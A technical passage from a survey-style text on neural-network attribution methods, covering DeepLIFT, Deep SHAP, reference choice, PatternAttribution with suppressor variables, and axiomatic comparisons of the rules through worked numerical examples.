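Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input failed the last two criteria. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave strong TAL1 matches a total score of zero or less for the "both" output, even though both motifs were present. The same problem occurs in the two-input example, where one of two necessary inputs gets no credit. Using RevealCancel in the dense layer corrected the problem.

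However, using RevealCancel in every layer gave noisier scores than using it in the dense layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers. Suppose a convolutional neuron with a reference of zero receives contributions of 2 and −3, so it stays off. Rescale gives both inputs a score of zero. RevealCancel gives them 1 and −1, because the positive contribution would have switched the neuron on if it had been added before the negative one. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the input to a neuron that stays off may be noise when convolutional neurons detect motifs.

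The exact Shapley values for that neuron are also 1 and −1, so the noise doesn't come from a poor approximation. The cleaner combination ignores weak signals, but as a result agrees less closely with the Shapley values. On the digits, however, RevealCancel worked better than Rescale, so the best choice of layers seems to depend on the task.

### Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee turned the connection with Shapley values into a general recipe. Their SHAP framework (short for Shapley additive explanations) treats a missing feature as unknown and uses the network's expected output given the known features. Calculating this exactly is usually too expensive. Deep SHAP simplifies it by assuming that the features are independent and that the network is close enough to linear for each unknown feature to be replaced by its average. The reference is therefore the average input, E[x]. The method then works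 through the network's components:

1. Calculate the exact Shapley values φ_i of a small component, such as a weighted sum, an activation function or a max pooling operation.
2. Divide each value by its input's difference from the average to get a multiplier, φ_i / (x_i − E[x_i]).
3. Combine the multipliers using DeepLIFT's chain rule.
4. Multiply each input's final multiplier by x_i − E[x_i].

For an activation function with one input, this gives the Rescale rule, since its only input is credited with the entire change in output. The method goes beyond the Rescale rule for components with several inputs.

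Shrikumar and colleagues avoided max pooling in their test networks and left its treatment as an open question. Max pooling is difficult to handle because the largest value may be in different positions for the input and the reference. Suppose a patch of two activations is (0, 3) for the reference and (5, 4) for the input. The maximum rises from 3 to 5, so the contributions should add up to 2. Ordinary backpropagation gives the first position a multiplier of 1, and since its activation has changed by 5, it gets a score of 5.

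The software package innsight can treat max pooling as average pooling in the backward pass. The resulting multipliers of ½ would give contributions of 2.5 and 0.5, which still don't add up to 2, the change in the maximum. Shapley values add up correctly because they average each position's effect over both orders in which the positions can be changed. Changing the first position raises the maximum by 2 if it is changed first and by 1 if it is changed second, so it gets 1.5, and the other position gets 0.5. Lundberg and Lee's algorithm sorts the values and calculates these scores for M inputs in time proportional to M² instead of M × 2^M.

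They also asked people to divide credit for a group's earnings. In the story, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, because their pay was set by the highest score. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men share credit for the first four dollars and only the first man earned the fifth. The answers of 52 participants agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods. This supports the idea that people find the Shapley value fair, but it doesn't test whether the scores describe what a neural network does.

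A more direct test repeated the digit experiment on 20 images, changing 8s into 3s. A newer version of DeepLIFT, revised to approximate Shapley values more closely, shifted the log-odds more than the original did.

Researchers are still adding components to this scheme. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, extend DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image network that scans a picture as several sequences and multiplies activations together. For a product y = ab, they use

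C_a = b⁰ Δa + ½ Δa Δb,  C_b = a⁰ Δb + ½ Δa Δb

which divides the interaction effect Δa Δb equally and matches the product's Shapley values. If a rises from 1 to 3 and b from 2 to 4, the product rises by 10, of which a gets 6 and b gets 4. With three factors, each pair divides its interaction in half and all three divide the remaining interaction into thirds.

### Why exact steps don't make an exact whole

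Chaining components together may not give the Shapley values of the network, even if every component's Shapley values are exact. One example is y = ReLU(max(x1, x2) − 1) with a zero reference, which outputs 1 at (2, 1).

The layer-by-layer calculation starts with the maximum, which rises from 0 to 2. The Shapley values for this rise are 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. The ReLU turns the rise of 2 into a rise of 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. Multiplying the Shapley values by 0.5 gives final scores of 0.75 for x1 and 0.25 for x2.

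For the whole network, however, x2 doesn't affect the output. On its own it raises the maximum only to 1, which doesn't pass the threshold, and when x1 is present it doesn't change the maximum. The Shapley values are therefore (1, 0). The ReLU's output doesn't change over the first half of the rise in the maximum. It increases over the second half, which only x1 can produce. The ReLU's multiplier averages over both halves, so x2 gets credit for raising the maximum even though this doesn't change the output.

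This can't happen when the network has one hidden layer and a linear output, because the Shapley values of a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of each function's Shapley values. RevealCancel is therefore exact in the two-input example. Each further nonlinear layer can introduce an error. Kakati and Puhan note that their rules match Shapley values only for individual products and that the complete explanation is not a Shapley attribution.

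*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT as a biased estimate of the Shapley values for a given reference. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation was less biased in experiments, but it needs more evaluations of the model. DeepLIFT needs a constant number, while Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation needs at least one per feature and possibly a number that grows with the square of the feature count. Shapley Explanation Networks make Shapley values easier to calculate by restricting the network's architecture, which somewhat limits what the network can learn.

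### Averaging over many references

Deep SHAP originally used the average input as its reference, which can also cause errors. Let f(x) = |x|, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and suppose the data consist of −1 and 1 in equal numbers. The average input is 0. With this reference, x = 1 gets a score of 1, even though the output is 1 for every example in the data and so there is nothing unusual to explain.

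Chen and colleagues show that the correct procedure for this kind of Shapley value is to calculate the scores against each reference separately and then average the scores:

φ_i(x) = (1/|D|) Σ_b φ_i(x, x^b)

where D is the set of references x^b. In the example, the scores against −1 and 1 are both 0, so their average is 0. The scores now add up to f(x) minus the average output over the references. For linear models, both procedures give the same answer. Current software generally uses the name DeepSHAP for this averaged version of DeepLIFT.

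Chen and colleagues also extended the Rescale rule from layers to chains of separate models. For example, a bank may predict a customer's risk partly from a credit score that another company calculates. The bank divides the score's contribution by the score's difference from its reference, and the company multiplies the result by each feature's contribution to the score. Neither has to reveal its model. In a simulation of this arrangement with home loan data, the extended rule was orders of magnitude faster than the best-performing general methods for estimating Shapley values.

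They recommend the method for finding faults in models and suggesting hypotheses, but less so for high-stakes decisions, partly because two networks that calculate the same function can get different scores. In its favour, they cite Sixt and colleagues' finding that DeepLIFT, unlike many other modified backward passes, depends on the parameters of later layers.

### How much depends on the reference

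The two-input example shows how far the reference can change the result. At (2, 1), the scores are:

| Reference | Change in output | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

All the scores satisfy summation-to-delta. An input that equals its reference always gets a score of zero, so choosing (0, 1) as the reference guarantees that x2 gets no credit.

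For images, a constant reference favours pixels that differ from it, as in the earlier example of the black ball that a heatmap could never highlight. Chen and colleagues observed this effect in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Dark pixels received little attribution with an all-black reference, but much more with 1,000 random training images as references. The researchers judged the second set of maps more sensible, though mainly by eye.

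The meaning of the scores also depends on the reference. Chen and colleagues explained a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. When they used the general population as the reference, his age and sex were among the most important features. When they used other older men, sex had no effect, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. The researchers suggest grouping people by characteristics such as age and sex, then using a person's own group as the references.

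One test replaced important features with their average values for older men, and scores based on older men did substantially better than scores based on the general population. Because the test used the same comparison group as the better-performing scores, it confirms that those scores measure contributions relative to older men, but not that older men are the right comparison group.

*ISeeU* (Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez, 2019) has the same ambiguity. It used DeepLIFT to explain an intensive-care model that used 22 measurements over 48 hours to predict death, with the average patient as the reference. For one 20-year-old patient, age was scored as strong evidence for survival. The patients' average age was about 64, so the score largely reflects how much younger this patient was than average. A doctor comparing young patients with one another would need a different reference.

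Recent papers in other fields give similar warnings. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) changed the reference for integrated gradients in a forecasting model to the long-term average state and obtained a different explanation of the same forecasts. According to the paper, neither explanation is wrong, but a map cannot be interpreted unless its reference is stated. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends testing several references and comparing the results with other attribution methods. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), which examined recordings of brain activity in depression, used 40 randomly selected training samples as references and cautions that the results may depend on the selection.

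Checking whether the scores add up can't help in choosing a reference, because they add up for every reference. Kakati and Puhan make this point about their own method, MambaLIFT, whose scores add up to within the computer's rounding error. They averaged over four references, each an image of random noise. MambaLIFT did better than a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for the same kind of network when they tested the maps by replacing pixels with the average colour, but not when they replaced them with blurred pixels.

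### DeepLIFT in genomics in 2025 and 2026

Genomics researchers still regularly use DeepLIFT and have largely settled on one kind of reference. They shuffle the sequence they want to explain, keeping the number of each pair of neighbouring letters the same. *UniChrom*, a paper on modelling contacts between distant parts of the genome, explains that shuffling this way breaks up motifs but preserves properties such as the proportion of G and C. The scores should then reflect the motifs rather than the overall composition.

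*ChromBPNet*, which predicts how accessible each stretch of DNA is to proteins, averages the scores over 20 such shuffles. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* applied it to windows of 2,114 letters and also averaged the scores over separately trained copies of the model. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* also used 20 shuffles, and *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* used 100.

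*MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* examined a DNA element that regulates the immune signal interferon. The study picked out short segments of the sequence with high scores and compared them with a database of known motifs. The scores narrow down which proteins might bind there, but the model's reliance on a motif is not in itself evidence that a protein binds to it in a cell.

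Software errors are another risk. DeepLIFT programs usually run ordinary backpropagation and replace the derivative only at layers they recognise as nonlinear. They treat a custom layer they don't recognise as linear and return incorrect scores. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a guide to a genomics software package, demonstrates this on a model of protein binding. With one such layer, the sum of the scores differed from the change in output by between 0.66 and 1.40. Splitting up the layer and registering its nonlinear part reduced the difference to about one ten-millionth.

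The package now checks the sum and warns the user if it is wrong. The check can detect an unrecognised layer, but not a rule that gives one of two necessary inputs no credit. The guide's code uses the Rescale rule, which applies the ratio Δy / Δz at nonlinear layers. The code's scores match those of the widely used Captum package on a simpler output. Rescale sometimes missed TAL1 when the simulated network needed both motifs. Averaging over shuffled references may reduce this problem, but a motif with a low score could still be necessary for the prediction. Removing the motif from the sequence and running the model again would test whether it is.

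## PatternAttribution and a linear model with background noise

The rules covered so far use a network's weights and activations, sometimes with reference inputs, but they don't account for how the inputs vary together in the training data. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argued that this omission makes the rules misleading even for a linear model. They proposed PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use training data to estimate which part of an input carries the signal.

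### A model that subtracts noise

Suppose a model receives two inputs,

x1 = s + d,  x2 = d

where s is the signal to recover and d is noise independent of it. For example, one microphone might record a voice and some traffic, and another only the traffic. The model y = x1 − x2 recovers the signal exactly. Its weights are w = (1, −1), so x2 has as much weight as x1, even though x2 on its own gives no information about s.

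The variable x2 is a suppressor variable, the statistical term for a variable that is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a model can still predict the disease better by using age to correct the reading.

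With a signal of s = 2, the methods give these scores for three values of the noise:

| Method | d = 1 | d = −1 | d = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient × input, basic rule, DeepLIFT with zero reference | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| z+ rule | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| w² rule | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| PatternAttribution | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

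The output is 2 in every column, so any change along a row comes from the noise. Gradient × input gives (s + d, −d), so both scores include the noise. For positive s, the z+ rule gives (s, 0) when d is positive and (s + d, −d) when d lies between −s and 0. When d is below −s, it gives the whole output to x2, which carries no signal. Changing DeepLIFT's reference doesn't help, because x2 still gets a score whenever its noise differs from the reference's.

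The weights depend heavily on the noise. If the second microphone recorded the traffic at half the volume, so that x2 = d/2, the model would need to compute x1 − 2x2, which gives x2 twice the weight of x1. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a linear model's weights show how to extract the signal, but not where in the input the signal is.

### Deriving the pattern

Kindermans and colleagues split the input x into a signal, a·y, which is proportional to the output y, and a remainder, x − a·y. They choose the vector a, called the pattern, so that the remainder is uncorrelated with the output.

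1. The condition is cov[x − a·y, y] = 0, which gives a = cov[x, y] / var[y].
2. Since y = wᵀx, this is the same as a = cov[x]w / (wᵀcov[x]w), where cov[x] is the covariance matrix of the inputs.
3. If s and d have variances σ_s² and σ_d², the rows of cov[x] are (σ_s² + σ_d², σ_d²) and (σ_d², σ_d²). Multiplying this matrix by w = (1, −1) gives (σ_s², 0).
4. The denominator is wᵀ(σ_s², 0) = σ_s², so a = (1, 0).

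The pattern describes how the inputs change, on average, when the output changes. Researchers in brain imaging had already used the same formula to interpret linear models.

PatternAttribution multiplies the weights by the pattern entry by entry, which gives (1, 0), and then multiplies the result by the output. The scores are therefore (s, 0), whatever the noise. In deep Taylor decomposition terms, its root point is x − a·y = (d, d), which is the recording with the voice removed. The basic rule's root point is (0, 0), which is the recording with both the voice and the traffic removed.

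### The backward pass through a network

In a deep network, each neuron has its own pattern, estimated from the activations that feed it. PatternNet runs ordinary backpropagation but replaces every weight w_ij with the pattern entry a_ij. The result is a picture of the estimated signal. PatternAttribution replaces the weight with the product of the two:

R_i = Σ_j w_ij a_ij R_j

In convolutions, the same replacement applies to the kernel's weights. The rest of the backward pass, including max pooling and ReLUs, is the same as for the gradient. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) therefore implements both methods with the same code and different parameters.

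ReLUs complicate the estimation of the patterns. A neuron's weights need to cancel noise only for inputs that activate it, because the ReLU discards negative sums anyway. The noise can therefore look quite different on the two sides of the threshold, and Kindermans and colleagues estimate a separate pattern for each side. If y is the neuron's sum before the ReLU, the pattern for active neurons is

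a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[xy] − wᵀE₊[x]E[y])

where E₊ is the average over training inputs with positive y and E is the average over all of them. PatternAttribution uses only a₊ in its backward pass.

The denominator makes wᵀa₊ equal 1, so each active neuron passes on exactly the relevance it has. But the shares don't depend on the current activations, so some relevance can go to inactive neurons. When this happens, the ReLU blocks that relevance and the total is no longer conserved.

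The network f = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) shows both effects. Suppose its training inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 4. At (2, 1), the backward pass works as follows:

1. The output's relevance is 1. It passes 0.75 to the first hidden neuron and 0.25 to the second.
2. The first hidden neuron passes its 0.75 to x1.
3. The second hidden neuron has weights (1, −1) and the pattern a₊ = (1.5, 0.5), whose product is (1.5, −0.5). It passes 0.375 to x1 and −0.125 to x2.

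The scores are (1.125, −0.125), which add up to the output, but x2 gets a negative score even though raising it raises the output. At (1, 2), the output is also 1, but the second hidden neuron is inactive and its 0.25 is lost, leaving scores of (0.75, 0). Different training data would give different scores for the same network and input.

### Experiments on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues tested their methods on VGG-16 with photographs from ImageNet. They estimated the patterns from half of the training images, which took three to four hours on four graphics processors, and evaluated the methods on 50,000 validation images.

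One test examined individual neurons. If the part of the input labelled as noise really is noise, no weighted sum of its entries should correlate with the neuron's output. The researchers used the other half of the training images to find the weighted sum with the highest correlation, and scored each estimate ŝ of the signal by

ρ = 1 − max_v corr(wᵀx, vᵀ(x − ŝ))

The w² rule's assumption that the signal lies along the weights worked to some extent in the first layer, but in higher layers it was hardly better than choosing random directions. The learned patterns did much better in every layer, and separate patterns for active and inactive neurons helped most in the fully connected layers. This is good evidence that the weights of a real network don't point along the signal either. It is a less neutral comparison between methods, because the patterns were designed to remove exactly this correlation.

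The other was an occlusion test on whole images. The researchers replaced patches of 9 × 9 pixels with their average colour, starting with the highest-scored, until they had covered 100 patches, about a sixth of the image. The network's confidence in its original answer fell fastest, by a large margin, with PatternAttribution using separate patterns. The basic rule came next, followed by the w² rule, PatternAttribution with a single pattern per neuron, and finally a random order.

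The poor result for single patterns is surprising, since they had separated signal from noise much better than the weights had. Good separation at individual neurons evidently doesn't guarantee a good heatmap. The comparison also didn't include the z+ rule. Sixt and colleagues later found that PatternAttribution's maps hardly change when the network's last layers are randomized.

### Two questions about the same input

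Kindermans and colleagues call (s, 0) the correct explanation for the linear model. It is correct as an account of which inputs carry information about the target, but an account of what the model computes should give x2 a non-zero score, because the model uses x2 to cancel noise. If the second microphone failed and sent only zeros, the output would change from s to s + d. An engineer who relied on PatternAttribution's score of zero might conclude that the microphone was unnecessary.

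Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish the two questions formally. Both inputs belong to the set of features that influence the model, but only x1 belongs to the set that depends statistically on the target. They accept that scores for influence can be useful for debugging, but they worry that people tend to read every high score as a sign that the feature is related to the target. For example, if a brain region gets a high score in a model that predicts a disease, researchers may discuss it as a correlate or even a cause of the disease.

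Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If the traffic gets louder, x1 and x2 rise by the same amount and the output stays the same. The output responds to x2 only if x2 changes while x1 doesn't, which requires either a change in the voice that exactly offsets the traffic or a fault in one of the microphones. This is a good reason to state which kind of change a score describes, but it doesn't make the score for x2 wrong, because faults do happen and the model's formula determines its output when they do.

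Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice between two kinds of Shapley value depends on the application. They found that the kind that fills in a missing feature without regard to the known features worked better for credit risk. The kind that uses the known features to infer a missing feature's likely value worked better for biological discovery. According to *ExplainerPFN* (2026), the first kind evaluates the model on feature combinations that never occur in practice, and the second inherits any errors in the estimated distribution.

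Even the second kind gives the suppressor a nonzero score. Let s and d be normally distributed with mean zero and equal variances, and take s = 2 and d = 1, so that the inputs are (3, 1). Given only x1 = 3, the expected output is 1.5, because on average half of x1 is signal. The expected output is 0 given only x2, and 2 given both inputs. The Shapley values are therefore 1.75 for x1 and 0.25 for x2. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains this effect as a form of collider bias. A collider is a variable with two separate causes, such as x1, which is caused by s and d. Once x1 is known, its causes become informative about each other, so x2 helps to determine s. A method can therefore be "true to the data" in this sense and still score inputs that are not individually related to the target.

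Occlusion tests can't show which of the two views is right. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, showed that removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, so methods that give it a high score do better on these tests. In the microphone example, replacing x2 with its average of zero raises the squared error from 0 to d². The occlusion test that favoured PatternAttribution on VGG-16 therefore measures what the network relies on, whereas the linear example was meant to show why it is useful to ignore some of what a model relies on.

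### Tests on images with known signals

Researchers who want scores to reflect the target have built datasets in which they know where the signal is. A 2021 benchmark by Wilming and colleagues used linear classifiers and 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal was in the two left corners and the added noise in the two upper corners, so the upper right corner contained only noise. The basic rule, the αβ rule and deep Taylor decomposition gave this corner substantial scores. PatternNet and PatternAttribution gave it low scores and performed best among the methods that explain individual images.

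However, their maps for individual images looked almost the same as their average maps and barely resembled the images. This follows from the formula, since in a linear model PatternAttribution always gives the product of w and a, and the input changes only the map's sign and overall size.

A fixed map is a disadvantage when the signal moves. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) trained networks to distinguish T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy 64 × 64-pixel backgrounds. Smoothing the noise made neighbouring pixels correlate, which turned parts of the background into suppressors. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task, and best on a nonlinear task where both shapes always appeared in the same places and the class depended on whether their signs matched. They were weaker on most other nonlinear tasks, especially when the shapes moved and rotated. With smoothed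 backgrounds, a simple edge detector that did not use the network beat nearly all 16 methods on the moving shapes.

### Later attempts to remove suppressors

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to solve this problem by calculating a new pattern for each input. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the network near the input by a linear model with weights w, then calculates that model's pattern from the training data, counting examples near the input more heavily.

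They illustrate it with three inputs, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where the class depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. The ideal classifier uses (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), whose gradient usually gives x3 a non-zero score. The covariance of x3 with the linear model's output is σ_d²(w1 − w2 + w3). The gradient's entries always satisfy w1 − w2 + w3 = 0, so the pattern entry for x3 is zero.

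This derivation assumes that the inputs have the same covariances near the chosen point as in the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the data are spread almost evenly in all directions, so the correlations between inputs disappear. The pattern then becomes proportional to w again, and x3 regains its score. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood large enough to show how the noise is shared, but small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

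The example also shows a weakness in defining an input's importance by its individual relationship with the target. Neither x1 nor x2 is related to the class on its own, because the class depends on whether their signs match. Under a literal reading of the definition, all three inputs would be unimportant.

On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal outperformed the other attribution methods on the nonlinear tasks, although edge detectors matched or beat it on moving shapes with smoothed backgrounds. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings using the true locations of the signal, which users don't know in practice. They also caution that the method needs representative training data and may not suit photographs in which objects aren't aligned.

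*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines a different remedy, transforming the inputs so that they no longer correlate. With the standard symmetric transformation, the weights and the pattern of a linear model become identical, but the new inputs are mixtures of the old ones. In the microphone example with equal variances, the weights become about (0.89, −0.45), and the second input now contains some of the voice, so its score is no longer a score for the second microphone.

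Suppressors also complicate the search for networks that exploit artefacts, one of the main uses of attribution. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark can get a high score because the network uses it to remove unwanted variation, rather than because it indicates the class. Attribution scores alone can't distinguish the two cases. Comparing how often the watermark appears in each class would be a useful first check, although it would miss a watermark that indicates the class only in combination with something else.

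## Three principles of fair allocation and which rules meet them

Occlusion tests favor suppressors, and their results are also hard to interpret more generally. When replacing pixels changes the output in an unexpected way, the cause may be the unnatural image, a fault in the network or a fault in the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that distinguished these causes, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that any fair division of an output should have.

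### The older axioms

Five axioms recur in this literature:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output minus the output at the reference. This is conservation as seen from the inputs.
- **Dummy:** an input on which the function doesn't depend gets a score of zero.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that play the same role get the same score.
- **Linearity:** if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
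- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.

Only the Shapley value satisfies the first four, and Sarpong and Commey outline the proof. It starts with an output that is 1 if every feature in a set T is present and 0 otherwise. Under dummy, features outside T get nothing, and under symmetry and completeness, each member of T gets 1/|T|. Any table of outputs for all subsets of features is a weighted sum of such outputs, so linearity determines the allocation in every other case.

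Sundararajan and colleagues use a weaker version of symmetry. It requires two inputs to receive equal scores only if swapping them never changes the function's output and they also have equal values. Integrated gradients satisfies this version.

According to a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, the only methods that always satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance are those that add up the gradient along a path from the reference to the input, or average the results over several such paths. A propagation rule makes one backward pass and follows no such path, so it usually breaks at least one of the four properties.

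### Two networks with the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate implementation invariance with these two networks:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The sums inside the outer ReLUs differ only when x1 is below 1. Neither sum is then positive, so both outputs are zero. The networks therefore compute the same function, and at (3, 1) both give 1. With a zero reference where one is needed, the rules give these scores:

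| Rule | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, bias in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Basic rule, bias left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| z+ rule | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

Rescale gives different scores because the two networks subtract the 1 in different places. In f, the subtraction happens in the outer neuron, whose sum rises by 2 while its output rises by 1, so a multiplier of 0.5 halves both inputs' contributions. In g, the subtraction affects only x1, so x2 keeps its full contribution of −1.

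Sundararajan and colleagues report that layer-wise relevance propagation also fails on this pair. The basic rule fails only if it leaves the bias out of the denominator. With the bias included, the rule equals gradient × input, and two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient. However, the rule then violates completeness, since the attributions (3, −1) add up to 2 rather than 1.

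The z+ rule passes here but fails on the two-input example, f = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2). For non-negative inputs, this network and its mirror image, ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1), both compute the smaller input. Yet the z+ rule gives all the credit to x1 in the first network and to x2 in the second. It also breaks symmetry, because x1 still gets all the credit in the first network at (1, 1), where the inputs are equal.

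How much this matters depends on what the scores are meant to describe. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network often has more parameters than it needs, so training from different random starting points can produce different weights for the same function. The scores should not depend on the starting point. A propagation rule can reasonably give f and g different scores if the user wants to know about the steps inside each network, because those steps do differ, but not if the scores are supposed to show how the inputs affect the output.

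### Dummy, linearity and the 2026 taxonomy

A rule can violate dummy and linearity when hidden neurons cancel. Consider y = ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1), which doesn't depend on x1. At (x1, x2) = (2, 1), the hidden neurons contribute 1, 2 and −2 to the output of 1. The z+ rule ignores the −2 and divides the output in proportion to the other two, so x1 gets 2/3 and x2 1/3. The γ rule with γ = 0.25 still gives x1 about 0.29. Explaining the three terms separately and adding the results would give x1 the correct score of zero, so both rules break linearity as well.

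DeepLIFT's Rescale rule can also give credit to an irrelevant input. If a final layer subtracts g from f, the network's output is always zero, so neither input has any effect. Yet Rescale's scores at (3, 1) are (−0.5, 0.5), the differences between the two pairs in the table. The same construction gives this result for any linear method that breaks implementation invariance.

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey published a taxonomy of additive attribution methods, meaning methods whose scores are supposed to add up to a change in output. It draws on 105 works, almost all from before 2025, and includes these verdicts:

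| Method | Completeness | Dummy | Symmetry | Linearity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolutional network | No | No | No | No | No |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Yes | Conditional | No | Yes | Conditional |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conditional |
| Deep SHAP | Conditional | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conditional |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

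Giving each method one row hides differences between its rules. Linearity holds for the basic rule but not for the z+ rule, and the ε rule isn't complete because it loses some relevance at every layer. The unconditional "yes" for DeepLIFT on the dummy principle is wrong for the Rescale rule, as the always-zero network shows. Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy also lists Rescale and the standard relevance rules as implementation invariant without conditions, but the networks f and g are a counterexample.

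### Independent effects and interaction effects

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) breaks a network's output into parts and traces how each method assigns them to the inputs. This can show which part a rule misallocated, whereas an axiom may show only that the rule has gone wrong.

Their example is a classifier that recognises a study room from three objects, each present (1) or absent (0):

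f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

The book adds 3 to the output on its own, which is an independent effect. The book, desk and lamp together add another 2, an interaction effect that disappears if any of them is missing. With all three present, the output is 5. The Shapley value divides the interaction effect equally, so the book gets 3 + 2/3 and the desk and lamp get 2/3 each. Scoring each object by how much the output drops when it alone is removed gives 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and lamp. These scores add up to 9 because this method counts the whole interaction effect for each object.

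For a general network, Deng and colleagues expand the output around the reference b as a Taylor series. Each term is a constant times a product of powers,

(x_1 − b_1)^κ_1 × … × (x_n − b_n)^κ_n

where the exponent κ_i is the degree of input i. A term with one input belongs to that input's independent effect ψ(i), and a term with several inputs belongs to the interaction effect J(S) of the set S that contains them. The output is therefore

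f(x) = f(b) + Σ_i ψ(i) + Σ_S J(S)

where S runs over all sets of two or more inputs. Deng and colleagues prove that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that requires no derivatives:

J(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(x_T)

Here T runs over all subsets of S, and x_T is the input with every feature outside T set to its reference value. For two inputs and a zero reference, the interaction is f(x1, x2) − f(x1, 0) − f(0, x2) + f(0, 0). A ReLU network has no Taylor series at its thresholds, so Deng and colleagues use a smooth substitute for the ReLU in their proofs, but the Harsanyi dividend applies to the real network.

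Each of the fourteen methods then amounts to a set of weights for sharing out these effects:

a_i = Σ_j w_ij ψ(j) + Σ_S w_iS J(S)

The weights can differ even between methods that satisfy most of the axioms. For the interaction x1²x2x3², integrated gradients divides the effect in proportion to the exponents (2/5, 1/5 and 2/5), while the Shapley value gives each input a third. Deng and colleagues suggest that the equal division may suit images better, because integrated gradients usually gives more of an interaction to pixels with larger values. In the two-input example, however, integrated gradients gives everything to the smaller input.

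### The principles and the verdicts

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful attribution:

1. **Low approximation error.** The scores should cover almost all of the terms in the expansion.
2. **No allocation to unrelated variables.** An independent effect should go only to its own input, and an interaction effect only to the inputs that take part in it.
3. **Complete allocation.** The shares of each effect should add up to exactly that effect.

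Their verdicts fall into five groups:

| Methods | Low approximation error | No unrelated allocation | Complete allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε rule, gradient × input, Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes |
| αβ rule, deep Taylor decomposition | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale and RevealCancel), Deep SHAP, Shapley value, integrated gradients, expected gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion of single features, prediction difference | Yes | Yes | No |
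| Occlusion of patches | Yes | No | No |

Grad-CAM scores regions of a late convolutional layer, the expected gradients method averages integrated gradients over many references, and prediction difference replaces a feature with several sampled values. Deng and colleagues treat the ε rule as gradient × input, which fails the first principle because it uses only first derivatives. Occlusion of single features fails the third because it counts interactions repeatedly, as in the study room example. The deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation are left out because neither divides up a change in output.

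### Why the αβ rule fails

The αβ rule fails at a single neuron. Let P be the sum of the neuron's positive contributions, N the sum of its negative contributions, and s its bias. The neuron's output is then y = σ(P + N + s), where σ is the activation function.

1. Expand the change y − σ(s) in powers of P and N. Some terms contain P, and others contain only N.
2. The αβ rule gives an input with the positive contribution z_i a share of α·z_i/P of the whole change.
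3. In a term that contains P, the division removes one factor of P and the multiplication puts z_i in its place. The input therefore gets a share only of effects in which it takes part.
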